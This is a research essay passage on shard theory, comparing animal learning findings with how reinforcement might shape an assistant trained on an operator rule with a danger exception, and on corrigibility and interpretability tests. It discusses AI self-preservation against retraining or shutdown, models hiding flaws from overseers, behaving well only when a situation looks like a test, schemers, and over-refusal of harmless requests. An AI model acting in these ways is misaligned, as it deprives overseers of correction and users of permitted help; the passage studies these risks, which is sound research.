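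Psychologists can test for proxies directly by teaching an animal to respond to a complex stimulus and then testing variations of it, a method described in the textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization*. In 1961 George Reynolds rewarded two pigeons for pecking at a white triangle on a red background, and gave them nothing for pecking at a white circle on a green one. He then showed them each part separately. One bird pecked mainly at the red and the other mainly at the triangle, though Reynolds had trained both the same way. The linear model would have divided the credit evenly between the two features. Two birds are a small sample, but they show that a reward schedule need not determine which of two perfectly matched features a learner picks up.

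### Persistence and breadth

A behaviour that earned intermittent reward usually takes longer to disappear, once the reward ends, than one that earned reward every time. This *partial reinforcement extinction effect* seems at first to make inconsistent reward especially powerful. In 1939 Lloyd Humphreys trained people to blink at a signal by following it with a puff of air. One group received the puff on every trial, and another received it on a random half of the trials. When the puffs stopped, the second group kept blinking at the signal for longer. Experiments that reward animals with food give the same result.

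*Persistence* is how long a behaviour continues in its old situation after the reward has stopped, and *breadth* is how many other situations it reaches. The partial reinforcement effect concerns persistence, so it does not imply that a value built by inconsistent reward will appear in more situations. Shard theory's claim that values are bound to situations concerns breadth.

Guttman and Kalish's experiment separates persistence from generalisation. Their pigeons had earned food only at unpredictable intervals, which made them persistent enough to keep pecking without food while the experimenters measured a whole gradient from a single bird. Yet the pigeons still pecked less as the colour moved away from the one they had trained on. Later experiments found that the shape of the gradient did not necessarily depend on how often reward came during short training, although long training on a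 sparse schedule made it slightly flatter.

Policy-gradient training could produce some of this persistence because the advantage compares the reward the agent receives with the reward it expects. If an act has always received a reward of 1, the first unrewarded attempt has an advantage of −1. If the act has received that reward half the time, the expected reward is 0.5 and the advantage is only −0.5, so the tendency to repeat the act weakens more slowly. Animals may instead persist because the end of intermittent reward is hard to notice. Both explanations concern what happens when training continues after the rewards change. Developers who stop training a network and fix its weights have no extinction phase, so breadth matters more to them unless they intend to train the model again.

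### Pigeons that finish what they started

Pope and Turner concede that shard theory conflicts with the finding that pigeons show something like the *sunk-cost effect*, the tendency to continue a course of action because of what one has already put into it. If people acquire this tendency from lessons about waste, animals without such lessons should not have it. Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton defended that view in 1999, arguing that adults apply a cultural rule against waste too widely, while young children and animals avoid the mistake because they rarely use abstract rules.

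In one experiment in *Sunk Cost* (2012), Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe let four pigeons earn food with 30 pecks at a green key or 10 at a red one. On some trials the green key went dark after 10, 15 or 20 pecks. The bird then pecked a key in the middle, so that staying and switching took the same effort, and chose between finishing the remaining pecks on green and starting the 10 on red.

Before they had pecked green, the birds preferred red. After 10 pecks at green, with 20 still to go, they went back to green 71% of the time, although red needed only 10. (With only four birds, this preference just missed statistical significance.) After 15 pecks they returned to green 89% of the time. After 20 pecks both keys needed another 10, so the birds had no reason to prefer either, but they chose green on 96% of trials. They had at least 30 training sessions, so they had plenty of chances to learn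 that red took fewer pecks.

A further experiment suggests that this bias depends on what the birds have learned. Pattison and colleagues trained four pigeons as before and obtained nearly the same figures (76.5%, 87.8% and 95.8%). For four others, the number of pecks still needed on green was random, regardless of how many the bird had already made. All four of these birds preferred the red key, however many pecks they had already made. The comparison is imperfect because, after 20 pecks, the second group still needed an average of about 19 more on green, while the first group needed only 10. After 10 pecks, though, the first group needed 20 more and the second about 19, and the groups still had opposite preferences.

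These results count heavily against the idea that sunk-cost behaviour requires human culture. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that reinforcement builds it. Every finished run on the green key ended in food, so credit assignment could have strengthened a tendency to keep pecking green once started, with the earlier pecks as part of the context for that tendency. But a shard theorist should also explain why many rewards that took fewer pecks on the red key did not build a stronger tendency, and the theory has no rule for shard strength that would predict this. The tendency could also be inherited. Pattison and colleagues consider that foraging animals may be disposed to stay too long in one patch, but add that the little experimental work on pigeons suggests, if anything, the reverse.

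Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012), in *The Sunk Cost Effect with Pigeons*, studied a version of the problem more directly relevant to the kinds of reward. A pigeon pecked at one key for food. In one condition, half the trials required 10 pecks, a quarter required 40, and the rest required 80 or 160, and the bird could not know in advance which it had. At any point it could peck a second key to abandon the trial and start another. Always persisting would take an average of 45 pecks per portion of food, compared with 21 for giving up whenever 10 pecks brought nothing. In an earlier experiment by Navarro and Fantino, three out of four pigeons persisted on every trial in this condition.

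Macaskill and Hackenberg then made the key flash whenever a bird had passed one of the smaller requirements without getting food. The food schedule stayed the same, but the birds persisted less in 10 of 13 comparisons, and one of the three birds stopped making the sunk-cost error entirely. Persistence usually rose when the experimenters removed the flashing. In some conditions, however, the signal led birds to give up when persisting would have taken less work.

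This comes close to turning inconsistent reward into conditional reward while everything else stays fixed. The match is not exact, because the birds could in principle have kept track of their own pecks without a light. But a feature that a learner can barely detect may work much like one it cannot detect at all, so whether a reward scheme is conditional depends on the learner as well as on the scheme.

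Experience also affected whether pigeons persisted. Macaskill and Hackenberg's pigeons had earlier persisted in the same condition as Navarro and Fantino's. After training in which giving up brought a large benefit, they gave up consistently, even when they returned to the original condition. Macaskill and Hackenberg suggest that pigeons persist by default when the two options differ too little, or when the right moment to leave is hard to recognise.

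### When one situation becomes two

In the linear model, a lesson in B partly erases what the agent learned in A. Animals often lose much less. In a typical experiment on *renewal*, an animal learns in one box that a tone signals a shock, and then hears the tone without shocks in a different box until it stops showing fear. The fear returns when the animal is put back in the first box, and often in a third box too, though usually less strongly. So the later lesson, that the tone is harmless, seems to depend more on its context than the original one. In the linear model, an earlier lesson carries over to a new situation no better than a later one.

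Mark Bouton, who did much of the research on renewal, held that a context retrieves the relation between signal and outcome that currently applies there. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* builds this into a simulation in which the context changes the learner's belief about which situation it is in but does not itself become associated with the outcome.

Samuel Gershman, Yael Niv and colleagues explain how a learner might draw such boundaries. In their *latent-cause* models, the learner assumes that hidden causes produce the events it observes, and it works out which cause is probably active. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes how the learner infers a new cause when the existing ones predict events badly. Fear then survives extinction because the learner stores "tone and shock" under one cause and "tone without shock" under another.

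The inference follows Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{cause}\mid\text{event}) \propto P(\text{cause})\,P(\text{event}\mid\text{cause}).$$

Suppose an animal has almost always received a shock after a tone. It gives a 95% chance to the old cause and a 5% chance to some new cause. A tone without a shock has a probability of 2% under the old cause and 50% under the new one. Then a tone sounds and no shock comes. Multiplying each cause's chance by the probability of this outcome gives 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 for the old cause and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for the new one. The new cause is now more probable, at 57%.

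The choice need not be all or nothing. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* explains that a learner may give some probability to each cause on the same trial. It learns a separate value for the tone under each cause, so a new value of zero does not interfere with the old one. ("Value" here means the outcome that the learner predicts, which is narrower than shard theory's use of the word.)

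These models also imply that changing conditions slowly could prevent the split. Suppose shocks have gradually become less frequent, until a tone without a shock has a 30% probability under the old cause. With the same starting chances, the learner now gives the new cause a probability of only 8%, so it mostly revises what it already believes. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports an experimental test of this idea. When shocks after the tone gradually became rarer, fear did not come back later. It did come back after ordinary extinction and after a schedule in which shocks became more frequent during the extinction phase. The results followed the same pattern whether fear was tested after a delay or after a reminder of the shock.

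If trained networks learned as latent-cause models describe, an abrupt change in reward would tend to create a separate value, and a gradual change would tend to overwrite the old one. But a policy-gradient update has no explicit step that infers a new cause, so two lessons stay separate only to the extent that they use different circuits. Latent-cause models do not explain all animal learning either. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* describes a form of extinction that erases the original memory, which these models do not explain. The paper's results agree with simulations of a rival model.

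A network with some memory might still learn to infer hidden causes, because doing so earns more reward. Suppose the two raters who disagree about deferring take day-long shifts. No single instruction reveals who is on duty, so the developers might regard the reward as inconsistent. But an agent that remembers how its last few answers were rated could work out which rater it has, so for that agent the reward is conditional. It could then learn to defer on one rater's days and refuse on the other's.

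## What the account predicts for a target with exceptions

Developers who train an AI system on a rule with exceptions use conditional reward, rewarding one behaviour in most situations and the opposite in the rest. The system can usually perceive some difference between the two kinds of situation, so shard theory should make predictions about such targets. One case is enough to derive them.

Suppose developers want an assistant to follow its *operator*, the business that uses it to serve its own customers, except when an instruction endangers someone. In training, most operators are travel companies that tell the assistant to change bookings, issue refunds and answer questions about baggage, and the developers reward it for complying. A few are online pharmacies, and some of these tell it to assure customers that they can safely double their dose of a painkiller. The developers reward it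 for refusing. All the dangerous instructions in training happen to concern medicines.

AI companies have published targets with exceptions. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to treat an operator like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer". Whatever the operator has told it, Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information "when life is at risk". In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks an assistant to follow all applicable instructions "except for those that conflict with a higher-authority instruction", and it rules out any help with "critical and high severity harms". Both companies explain many of their exceptions. Anthropic does so partly because it hopes Claude will understand the reasons and apply them in cases nobody foresaw.

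### Six predictions

Pope, Turner and Udell did not work out what the theory implies for a rule with exceptions in their 2022 essays. The predictions below are derived from the four-step argument and the formula for how a lesson spreads. Where someone had already stated part of a prediction, the entry mentions it.

1. The rule and the exception each hold best near their own training situations. The assistant should be most reliable when it changes bookings and when it refuses to recommend overdoses, and less reliable in situations further from these. *Shard Theory* contains the general principle, but its application to rules and exceptions is a derivation.

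2. In a borderline case, the more strongly activated tendency wins, whatever the reason for the exception. Suppose a coach company tells the assistant to schedule a driver for nineteen hours without a break. This is dangerous, but it looks like a booking, so the assistant will probably comply. A person who understood the exception would ask how likely someone was to get hurt. This prediction is a derivation.

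3. Training does not settle what the assistant does in situations unlike any in which it earned reward, such as running a chemical plant for a year. *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, a list of difficulties from a brainstorming session with Udell, includes a version of this. If certain observations activate a shard, a new situation may not contain those observations, and the behaviour may then disappear.

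4. The behaviour that earns reward in more kinds of situations becomes the default. An assistant with many lessons about complying and few about refusing will tend to comply in unfamiliar situations. Turner uses similar reasoning when he gives his diamond robot only a weak shard for human approval, because approval caused few of its rewards. The application to exceptions is a derivation.

5. The order of training matters. If the assistant already complies with 99% of the pharmacies' instructions when the developers begin to reward refusal, it produces very few refusals for them to reward. The average push towards refusing is then about 25 times weaker than if it complied half the time. But in the earlier example with two lessons, the later lesson had more influence on a new topic. The theory thus implies that order matters without implying that the earlier lesson always wins. This is also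 a derivation.

6. The exception can spread to harmless cases, and the rule to harmful ones, wherever they share features. The assistant may refuse to send customers reminders about their prescriptions, because these also mention doses. It may comply with the coach company because timetables and passenger names are familiar from bookings. This too is a derivation.

People who train neural networks would expect several of these predictions anyway. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes a similar pattern in *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* without relying on shard theory. He imagines a trained AI's morality as a landscape with peaks at the exact scenarios it met in training and troughs where training reached least. He recalls that ChatGPT for a while refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but answered when someone typed the question in alternating capitals. He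 also thinks an AI could behave well on short tasks but not on long ones, since nobody has time to train it on many year-long examples.

The prediction about borderline cases is more distinctive. To test it, developers could write pairs of equally dangerous instructions, one phrased like a pharmacy's and the other like a travel company's. They would also need to check that the assistant can identify the danger in both when asked directly. If it refuses the pharmacy's version much more often, its refusals depend on resemblance to the training cases. If it refuses both equally often, it has probably learned something closer to the reason for refusing.

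*Failure modes* also describes how the balance between rule and exception could change as a system becomes more capable. It examines a plan to instil shards for *corrigibility*, the willingness to let people correct or modify the system, and then scale the system up. If training keeps these shards simple while others grow more intelligent, the corrigibility shards will eventually lose their influence. Alternatively, shards that reject plans directed against humans might become so dominant that a very capable system rejects almost every plan it thinks of, because its more powerful plans would be less likely to pass.

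In his reply to the list, Turner was wary of asking whether one could get corrigibility, because he thought the question would draw people back into old debates where they held fixed positions. He said he was considering a different range of values for an AI. He did not address what happens when the observations that activate a shard are missing, though he said he had more thoughts than time to type them.

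### When the network represents danger

All six predictions depend on which features the network uses to separate the two kinds of situation, and this is their main qualification. If it refuses in response to words about medicines, the exception will apply to medicines. If it represents danger as a single feature and refuses in response to that feature, the exception will apply wherever it detects danger.

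In the earlier numerical example, the agent earned one reward for deferring about bookings and one for refusing about medicines, and it then had a 53% chance of refusing on a new topic. If the weight specific to medicines represents danger instead, a new dangerous situation activates it along with the shared weight, and the chance of refusal rises to 68%. For the coach schedule, which also activates the weight for bookings, the chance rises from 41% to 56%. It remains lower there because past rewards for handling bookings still make the agent more likely to comply.

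A slightly larger version of the model shows the effect of longer and more varied training. Suppose the developers reward complying on nine harmless topics and refusing on either one or three dangerous topics. They train the assistant until it gives the rewarded response 88% of the time on each topic (a logit of 2 in favor of that response). Each topic has its own weight, and all topics share another. If the network has a feature for danger, the dangerous topics also share a weight for that feature. All weights start at zero. The table gives the chance that the assistant refuses an instruction on a topic that was not in its training.

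| Feature for danger | Dangerous topics in training | Refusal if the new topic is dangerous | Refusal if the new topic is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 19% | 19% |
| No | 3 | 28% | 28% |
| Yes | 1 | 55% | 17% |
| Yes | 3 | 75% | 18% |

More lessons about danger make an assistant with a "danger" feature refuse more of the dangerous instructions and hardly any more of the harmless ones, while an assistant without the feature only becomes warier of everything unfamiliar. When medicines are the only dangerous topic, "medicines" and "danger" are always active together and receive equal credit. With three dangerous topics, every lesson about refusing changes the weight for danger, which ends up three times as large as the weight for any one of those topics. However, the model has its features from the start, so the figures don't show how likely a real network is to have the right one.

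There is some reason to expect language models to have it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a model learns from vast amounts of human text before developers try to shape its motives. It therefore needs to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to structure its motives later. The same should hold for the concept of danger. But Carlsmith acknowledges that a model can also understand a concept without acting on it.

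A model may also have several concepts that fit the rewards equally well. Seth Herd, who has written about the problems of instruction-following, gives honesty as an example. A language model probably has representations of honesty in general, honesty when someone can check, and honesty when it matters, and reward for honest answers might strengthen mostly one of these. In the running case, the assistant could learn to refuse all dangerous instructions, only those dangerous to a customer, or only those whose danger the people rating its answers tend to notice.

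Human raters are a particular problem because their errors often follow a pattern. If raters reliably notice overdoses but overlook exhausted drivers, "danger that raters notice" predicts reward better than danger does. More examples from the same raters would strengthen the wrong feature. A critic made this objection to Turner's diamond story, which allowed for occasional mistakes in giving reward but not for systematic ones.

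A network could also connect an exception with the wrong reason. In its constitution, Anthropic worries that a model that learns to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person, might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. That trait would also affect conversations unrelated to emotions. In the running case, an assistant that refused dangerous instructions to avoid blame might comply whenever the operator accepted responsibility in writing.

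### Is a narrow target easier than human values?

The six predictions suggest that a rule with even one exception may be no easier to instil than the whole of human morality. If training on such a rule produces several values, developers need each of them to be active in the right situations and at the right strength. Human values looked so difficult to instil because they pose the same kind of problem. This is an argument against choosing a narrow target because human values seem too complicated, as many developers do.

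Shard theory also makes human values seem more achievable as a target. If Pope and Turner are right, human values are a collection of contextual influences that grew from fairly crude rewards, and there are billions of examples of reinforcement producing them. The evidence on obedience with exceptions is less encouraging. Participants in Milgram's first experiment had presumably learned both to cooperate with authorities and to avoid hurting people, yet most obeyed to the end.

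One reply is that a conditional rule can be a single simple concept. A driver can learn "stop at a red light except when a police officer waves you through" as "follow the traffic authorities". Similarly, "follow the operator except when an instruction endangers someone" roughly describes what a decent employee does, and the human text a model is trained on describes many such employees. How simple a rule is for the network depends on how much it has to add to the concepts it already has, and the number of clauses in the English sentence is a poor guide to that.

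This reply works only if training selects the simple concept. A network that has the concept of a decent employee can still earn every reward by refusing whenever a pharmacy mentions a larger dose. So developers cannot assume that a target with exceptions will be easy to learn, although it can be.

Another reply is that full human values contain many more exceptions. People should keep promises, but not when keeping one would mean leaving a child to drown. They should tell the truth, but perhaps not to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. If each exception makes a target harder to instil, human values must be harder to instil than a rule with one exception. An assistant that refuses dangerous instructions needs to recognise danger, but it does not need to know how to weigh loyalty against fairness or what makes a life go well.

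This seems to defeat the argument for the running case, though much depends on how the developers word the exception. If they wrote "except when an instruction is unethical", the exception would cover nearly all of human morality, and the target would only look narrow. "Except when it causes harm" falls between a narrow exception and that broad one, because people disagree about whether an insult or a lost job counts as harm.

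### Corrigibility as the only target

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would avoid mixed targets by training an AI only to be corrigible. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a model whose overriding objective is to empower designated people, its *principals*, to guide, correct and control it. Ordinary users are not principals, and in the running case the operators would not be either.

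Harms thinks corrigibility is a much simpler concept than human values, so imprecise training has a better chance of coming close to it. He also thinks a near miss would be easier to repair. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist change. For example, an agent that wants paperclips will get fewer of them if someone changes what it wants. A corrigible agent would help its principals change it. If training produces a mostly corrigible agent, its principals may be able to correct the rest. Harms compares this to a marble rolling towards the bottom of a basin.

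In his view, adding a second goal spoils this advantage. An agent that developers train to be both corrigible and ethical will learn only an approximation of ethics, and it may defend that approximation against the people who want to improve it. The assistant in the running case could have this problem, because if it refuses whatever it considers dangerous, it might also refuse retraining that it considers dangerous.

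In Harms's scheme, the developers, as the assistant's principals, would tell it to serve operators and to refuse instructions that endanger someone, instead of training the exception as a separate value. The assistant would obey because they had told it to. If the developers themselves gave it a dangerous instruction, it would check repeatedly that they understood the consequences and then comply, even if they had asked for a biological weapon. Harms thinks misuse is probably the greatest flaw of his proposal.

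Shard theory gives some support to Harms's case for training on corrigibility alone, though he does not rely on it. If developers reward deference to the principals in every training situation, the reward is consistent, so the agent should learn a broader tendency to defer than it would from a rule with exceptions.

But corrigibility may also involve a general rule with an exception. Almost any training in useful skills teaches an agent to protect itself from damage, and Harms accepts that a corrigible agent should take shelter from an electromagnetic pulse that would fry its circuits. It should also let its principals shut it down, so its self-protection needs an exception for them. Harms considers the pressure toward self-protection from ordinary competence perhaps the best argument against his proposal. Shard theory makes the worry more specific, because many kinds of task would reward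 self-protection, while only a few might teach the agent to accept shutdown.

A single target can also produce several values because the agent may come to value proxies for it. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that Turner's robot would end up with subgoals about glittering things, stones cut in stylised ways and being near diamonds rather than there being diamonds. Turner asked why Soares had written "rather than" instead of "in addition to". He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly and called this a primary way for his own story to go wrong, but he thought relatively simple interventions would plausibly solve the problem. Extra values are more worrying for corrigibility. A robot that likes glitter as well as diamonds will still make diamonds, but an AI that wants its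 principals to approve of it as well as to stay in control may hide its mistakes from them.

Harms has since withdrawn parts of his case. He found that his mathematical definition of corrigibility would give an agent a reason to ruin the world. He also came to think that the image of a basin leaves out a difficulty, because a small improvement in corrigibility may require a large change in the network, which can introduce new faults. He now expects that, without a better theory of how minds work, visible faults will disappear long before an agent is safe in new situations. He still prefers corrigibility to the alternatives, but there is very little evidence on whether training can produce it. When he spoke to Robert Wiblin in October 2025, essentially nobody had followed up the idea with benchmarks, training runs or empirical papers.

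### Instruction-following and broader training

Herd also prefers a simple target. He concentrates on instruction-following, mainly because he thinks developers are likely to choose it whether or not it is a good idea. He also thinks that following instructions from specific people is easier to define sharply than most other categories. He considers reinforcement too imprecise to produce an exact balance of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so a developer who aims for one has to accept whatever balance training produces. He thinks a long specification makes this problem worse once a model has more freedom to act.

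Herd recommends broader training to make any target carry over to new situations. He used to work in a laboratory that trained neural networks to recognise everyday objects. A network trained only on forks with three to five tines may fail on a fork with two or six, even if the training examples covered many materials, angles and kinds of lighting. Developers can add examples that vary in ways that matter to the decision, such as the number of tines, and others that vary in ways that should not matter, such as the lighting.

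In the running case, the first kind of variety would mean more types of danger, such as tired drivers, faulty car seats and gas leaks. This would give the danger feature credit that no single topic shares, as in the table. The second kind would mean more types of operator, tone and format. The variety among operators would make the exception less likely to become tied to pharmacies. Herd would also include decisions that assistants rarely face, such as whether to evade human control.

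Alexander describes a similar plan: developers find the troughs and train the model on them one by one. They could set up tempting situations to see where it misbehaves, or have a trusted AI generate a million strange scenarios and report the worst results. He thinks this might work if the model does not resist. A model that acted to preserve its current goals would hide its troughs or behave as if the training had removed them, so the plan requires the model to already have some of the corrigibility that Harms wants to train directly.

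Unusual scenarios are also alike in that they look like tests. When Herd proposed broader training, a commenter objected that Anthropic appeared to have done something like it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become more aware of being in an evaluation. Herd agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired. Shard theory suggests one way this could happen. If all the rewards for not evading control come in contrived scenarios, the model may learn to behave well when a situation looks like a test.

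### How much error a narrow target tolerates

Carlsmith asks how accurate an AI's motives need to be. He accepts that they would have to be exactly right if people let the AI shape the entire future as it wished. But he thinks developers should want AIs that follow instructions without going rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power, and he expects this to be possible with much less accurate motives. A narrow target could then be the better choice even if it were just as hard to instil exactly as a broader one.

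He imagines two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that agrees with honesty throughout training. The second AI may go wrong in some strange case, but it may never meet such a case, and a mistake need not be a catastrophe. The assistant in the running case might likewise learn a concept of danger that leaves out slow risks. It would then refuse to recommend overdoses but approve the driver's nineteen-hour shift. This failure is serious because people could die, but it is not an attempt to take over the world.

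Carlsmith compares this with image recognition. A network whose concept of a cat differs a little from ours can still recognise most new photographs of cats, but the difference would probably matter much more if someone used it to construct the most catlike image possible. He thinks rejecting bad actions is closer to recognising cats, whereas pursuing the best possible future is closer to constructing the perfect one. Writers on AI risk have argued that slightly wrong values would lead to a worthless future, but Carlsmith has not seen a comparable argument that slightly wrong criteria for corrigibility would lead to disaster. Shard theory does not provide one either, because it predicts where an assistant will fail but not how bad the failures will be.

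The tolerance has limits, because shard theory predicts the least about situations that share few features with those in training. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith explains that developers cannot safely test the situations that matter most. The only way to find out whether an AI would seize power if it really could is to take that risk, so developers have to train it in safe situations and rely on what it learned there. Carlsmith thinks the gap between the two kinds of situations could sometimes be small. For example, developers could keep training the AI on a random sample of its real tasks, so that it could not tell which tasks they were watching.

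The strength of the exception is also a problem. A large enough benefit will outweigh an exception that is too weak, while an absolute one may make the AI so obsessed with avoiding any possible violation that it is of little use. Carlsmith favours a strong but finite weight, although an AI that pursues a distant goal very hard may still look for a harmful route that its constraints do not quite cover.

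He also suggests that a constraint can work as a filter. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. In the linear model, the tendency to refuse is instead one number in a sum, so enough rewards for complying can outweigh it. A real network could learn either arrangement, and both could earn the same rewards in training. They would lead to different behavior on an instruction that is plainly dangerous but otherwise identical to thousands the assistant was rewarded for following.

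## Several situation-bound values or one conditional goal

An assistant that filters out dangerous instructions can earn the same rewards in training as one that adds up competing tendencies, so their rewards can't be used to distinguish them. Shard theory's main claim has the same problem, because a critic can always describe an agent with several situation-bound values as having one conditional value, and that description will fit everything the agent did in training.

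### A patchwork as a single function

Suppose an agent has several shards. In situation $x$, shard $i$ is active to degree $g_i(x)$, and it favours outcome $o$ by the amount $u_i(o)$. If the agent chooses the outcome with the highest total, it maximises

$$U(x,o)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,u_i(o).$$

Shards that are each active in one situation can be written together as one function $U$ of situation and outcome, so the agent has one conditional goal. Conversely, given any such $U$, we can define a shard for each situation that is active only there and ranks outcomes as $U$ does. Even an agent that only twitches can be described this way, because $U$ can give the highest score to whatever twitch comes next. If a value is any function that fits an agent's behaviour, there is no fact about how many values the agent has.

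A real question remains in the running example, where an assistant should follow its operator's instructions except when they endanger someone. Suppose its training contains only travel companies' instructions and instructions to recommend an overdose. One assistant learns a tendency to comply with travel instructions (a logit of 2) and a separate tendency to refuse when an instruction mentions a dose (a logit of −2). Another learns to comply with everything (a logit of 2) unless it detects danger, which subtracts 4. The table gives the chance that each complies.

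| Instruction | Travel and dose tendencies | Comply unless dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Change a booking (in training) | 88% | 88% |
| Recommend a double dose (in training) | 12% | 12% |
| Schedule a driver for nineteen hours | 88% | 12% |
| Remind a customer about a prescription | 12% | 88% |

More training examples of the first two kinds would never distinguish these assistants, although they do opposite things on the last two instructions. Even those responses don't show how many values each assistant has. The first may have a single goal with an odd condition, which is to serve the operator unless a dose comes up. The second may have one value for serving operators and another for keeping people safe. New cases show which feature the exception depends on, but someone has to look inside the network or change it to find out whether the rule and the exception are separate values.

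Udell accepts part of the critic's point. In *Shard Theory* he treats shards as the form a utility function takes in an agent with limited resources. A complete ranking of possible worlds would be far too large for a brain to store, so the brain stores an approximation made of a few terms, each of which is a shard. Turner makes a more specific claim in a comment under *Unpacking shard theory as hunch question theory and insight*. If an agent trains on mazes with the entrance on the left and the exit somewhere in the right half, he expects it to learn more than an exit search that it runs everywhere. It may also learn a component that favours going right. He conceded that the theory was not yet making precise predictions and that calling it a theory may have been a mistake.

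### Finding a shard

Turner's claim is about components, so testing it requires a way to recognise them. In December 2022, Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, objected that shard theory had neither a precise definition of a shard nor a procedure for finding shards in a given agent. He agreed that researchers need a more detailed model of agents than the usual rational maximiser. But he was not convinced that shards were the right unit, partly because he would not know how to identify them in a neural network or even in himself. He asked for a formal model, even a very simple one.

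Without such a procedure, a theorist can choose the shards after seeing the behaviour. If the assistant refuses to schedule the exhausted driver, the theorist can credit a danger-shard, and if it complies, a stronger booking-shard. The six predictions for a rule with exceptions avoid this problem only because the relevant features are specified beforehand.

*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) accepts that reinforcement stores behaviours that earned reward, but asks why they should split into distinct shards, and what it would mean for shards to compete or form coalitions inside a neural network. These are fair questions, because a network could store thousands of rewarded responses without natural boundaries between them. A later study of a maze-solving agent, *Exploring shard like behavior*, still describes the mechanistic definition of a shard as an open question.

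*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* makes the most concrete proposal. It replaces the similar reinforcement events in Pope and Turner's definition with similar updates to the network. Each reward updates the network's adjustable numbers in some direction. Researchers would record many of these updates and train a *sparse autoencoder* on them, a network that learns a list of directions and rebuilds each update as a sum of a few of them. Each direction on the list would count as a shard. The post gives no results and lists some obstacles. The updates take up a lot of memory, the autoencoder may be too large to train, and there may be no short sum that reproduces an update well.

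Rosser (2026) did something similar in *Gradient Atoms*, but used worked examples instead of rewards and didn't mention shards. The two kinds of training are close enough for the method to carry over, since learning from an example amounts to a policy-gradient update with the advantage fixed at 1. Rosser took a language model with four billion parameters and calculated the direction in which training on each of 5,000 instruction-response pairs would move it. Rosser then looked for 500 components that could be combined, a few at a time, to account for each direction.

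Most components were of little use. Rosser scored each by how similar the directions were among the 20 examples that relied on it most, with 1 meaning identical. Only 43 of the 500 scored above 0.1, and five scored above 0.5. The clearest ones corresponded to kinds of task, such as simple arithmetic, correcting grammar and answering yes or no. Rosser could also change the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a component. One could raise the share of test answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94% or lower it to zero. Another controlled whether the model asked for missing information. The model did so half the time at first, but never after Rosser suppressed the component.

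Rosser's components grouped examples by how the model responded rather than by subject. If refusals behaved the same way, a single component might cover both pharmacies and coach companies, which would be slight evidence against the model learning a separate refusal for each topic. But the training set was a general mixture and included no test of what happens when the right response to a request depends on its subject. The method also produces as many components as the researcher asks for, so a network with one conditional rule would yield components too.

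*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the adjustable numbers of a language model into components and suggests also using them to measure how much a single training step changes each one. A developer could then check whether a reward for refusing an overdose strengthens the same component as a reward for refusing the nineteen-hour shift. The third step of the shard-theory argument, about how far lessons spread, could then be measured inside the network.

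### Two rivals and three tests

In shard theory, the assistant's rule and its exception have different sources in the network, and either could exist without the other. In one rival account, both follow from a single standard, such as what a decent employee would do, which the model may already have learned from training on text. In another, the assistant pursues whatever earns good grades, so it complies and refuses for the same reason.

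*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post about which motives training favours, describes three types of AI that could behave identically in training. *Fitness-seekers* aim at reward or at whatever else lets their way of thinking survive training, *kludges* pursue a set of proxies fitted to the training tasks, and *schemers* cooperate in training in order to gain power later. Only the kludge resembles what shard theory expects. An AI that cheats on tests because it wants reward may find new ways to get reward after training, while one that cheats out of a collection of habits is much less likely to do so.

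Three experiments could help to separate these accounts.

Researchers could test whether the rule and the exception are separate by finding the parts of the network that make the assistant comply, silencing them, and checking whether it still refuses dangerous instructions more often than harmless ones. It should if the two are separate, but the distinction should break down if both come from one standard or from a concern with grades.

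The order matters because an assistant that follows "comply unless dangerous" will comply with everything once it cannot detect danger. Silencing the exception and finding the rule intact therefore shows very little. Under this test, the right-hand assistant in the table also has two values if one part of its network produces the +2 and another the −4. This seems right because those parts could exist separately, even if a single sentence describes them naturally.

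The result is harder to interpret when both values fail together. Udell notes that shards may share the circuits that recognise features or may each have their own. Silencing a shared circuit would damage both values even if they were otherwise separate, so researchers should silence the parts that turn recognition into a decision. They should also silence unrelated parts of a similar size for comparison. When Rosser pushed the component for yes-or-no answers too far, the model became incoherent, and an incoherent model's behaviour is weak evidence about its values.

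**Retraining the assistant in one situation can test whether its values are separate.** Suppose the assistant can rate danger from 0 to 1 and refuses anything above 0.5. Its developers find that it recommends a mixture of painkillers with a danger of 0.4, so they train it to refuse pharmacy instructions above 0.3. If it has a single standard, it should become stricter everywhere and start refusing to approve a twelve-hour driving shift that also has a danger of 0.4. If it has separate values, it should become stricter about medicines but still approve the shift. An assistant that pursues good grades should change its answers about shifts only if it thinks the people who grade its pharmacy answers grade those too.

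If retraining on pharmacies also changes how the assistant treats coach companies, that is stronger evidence for a single standard than the lack of such a change would be for separate values. In the linear model, an update changes each weight in proportion to how active its feature is. An instruction with a danger of 0.4 therefore changes the weight for danger only 0.4 times as much as the weight for medicines, whose feature is fully active, so even an assistant that started with a single standard could learn a new habit about pharmacies from the retraining. Researchers would also need to check harmless bookings, because if the assistant refuses those more often too, it may have become warier of everything.

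One test uses situations that share the reason for the exception but not its surface features. The coach company's nineteen-hour shift is an example, and the two assistants in the first table respond to it in opposite ways. The test is better at showing what condition triggers the exception than at showing how many values the agent has, because a separate value for refusing may also respond to danger in general.

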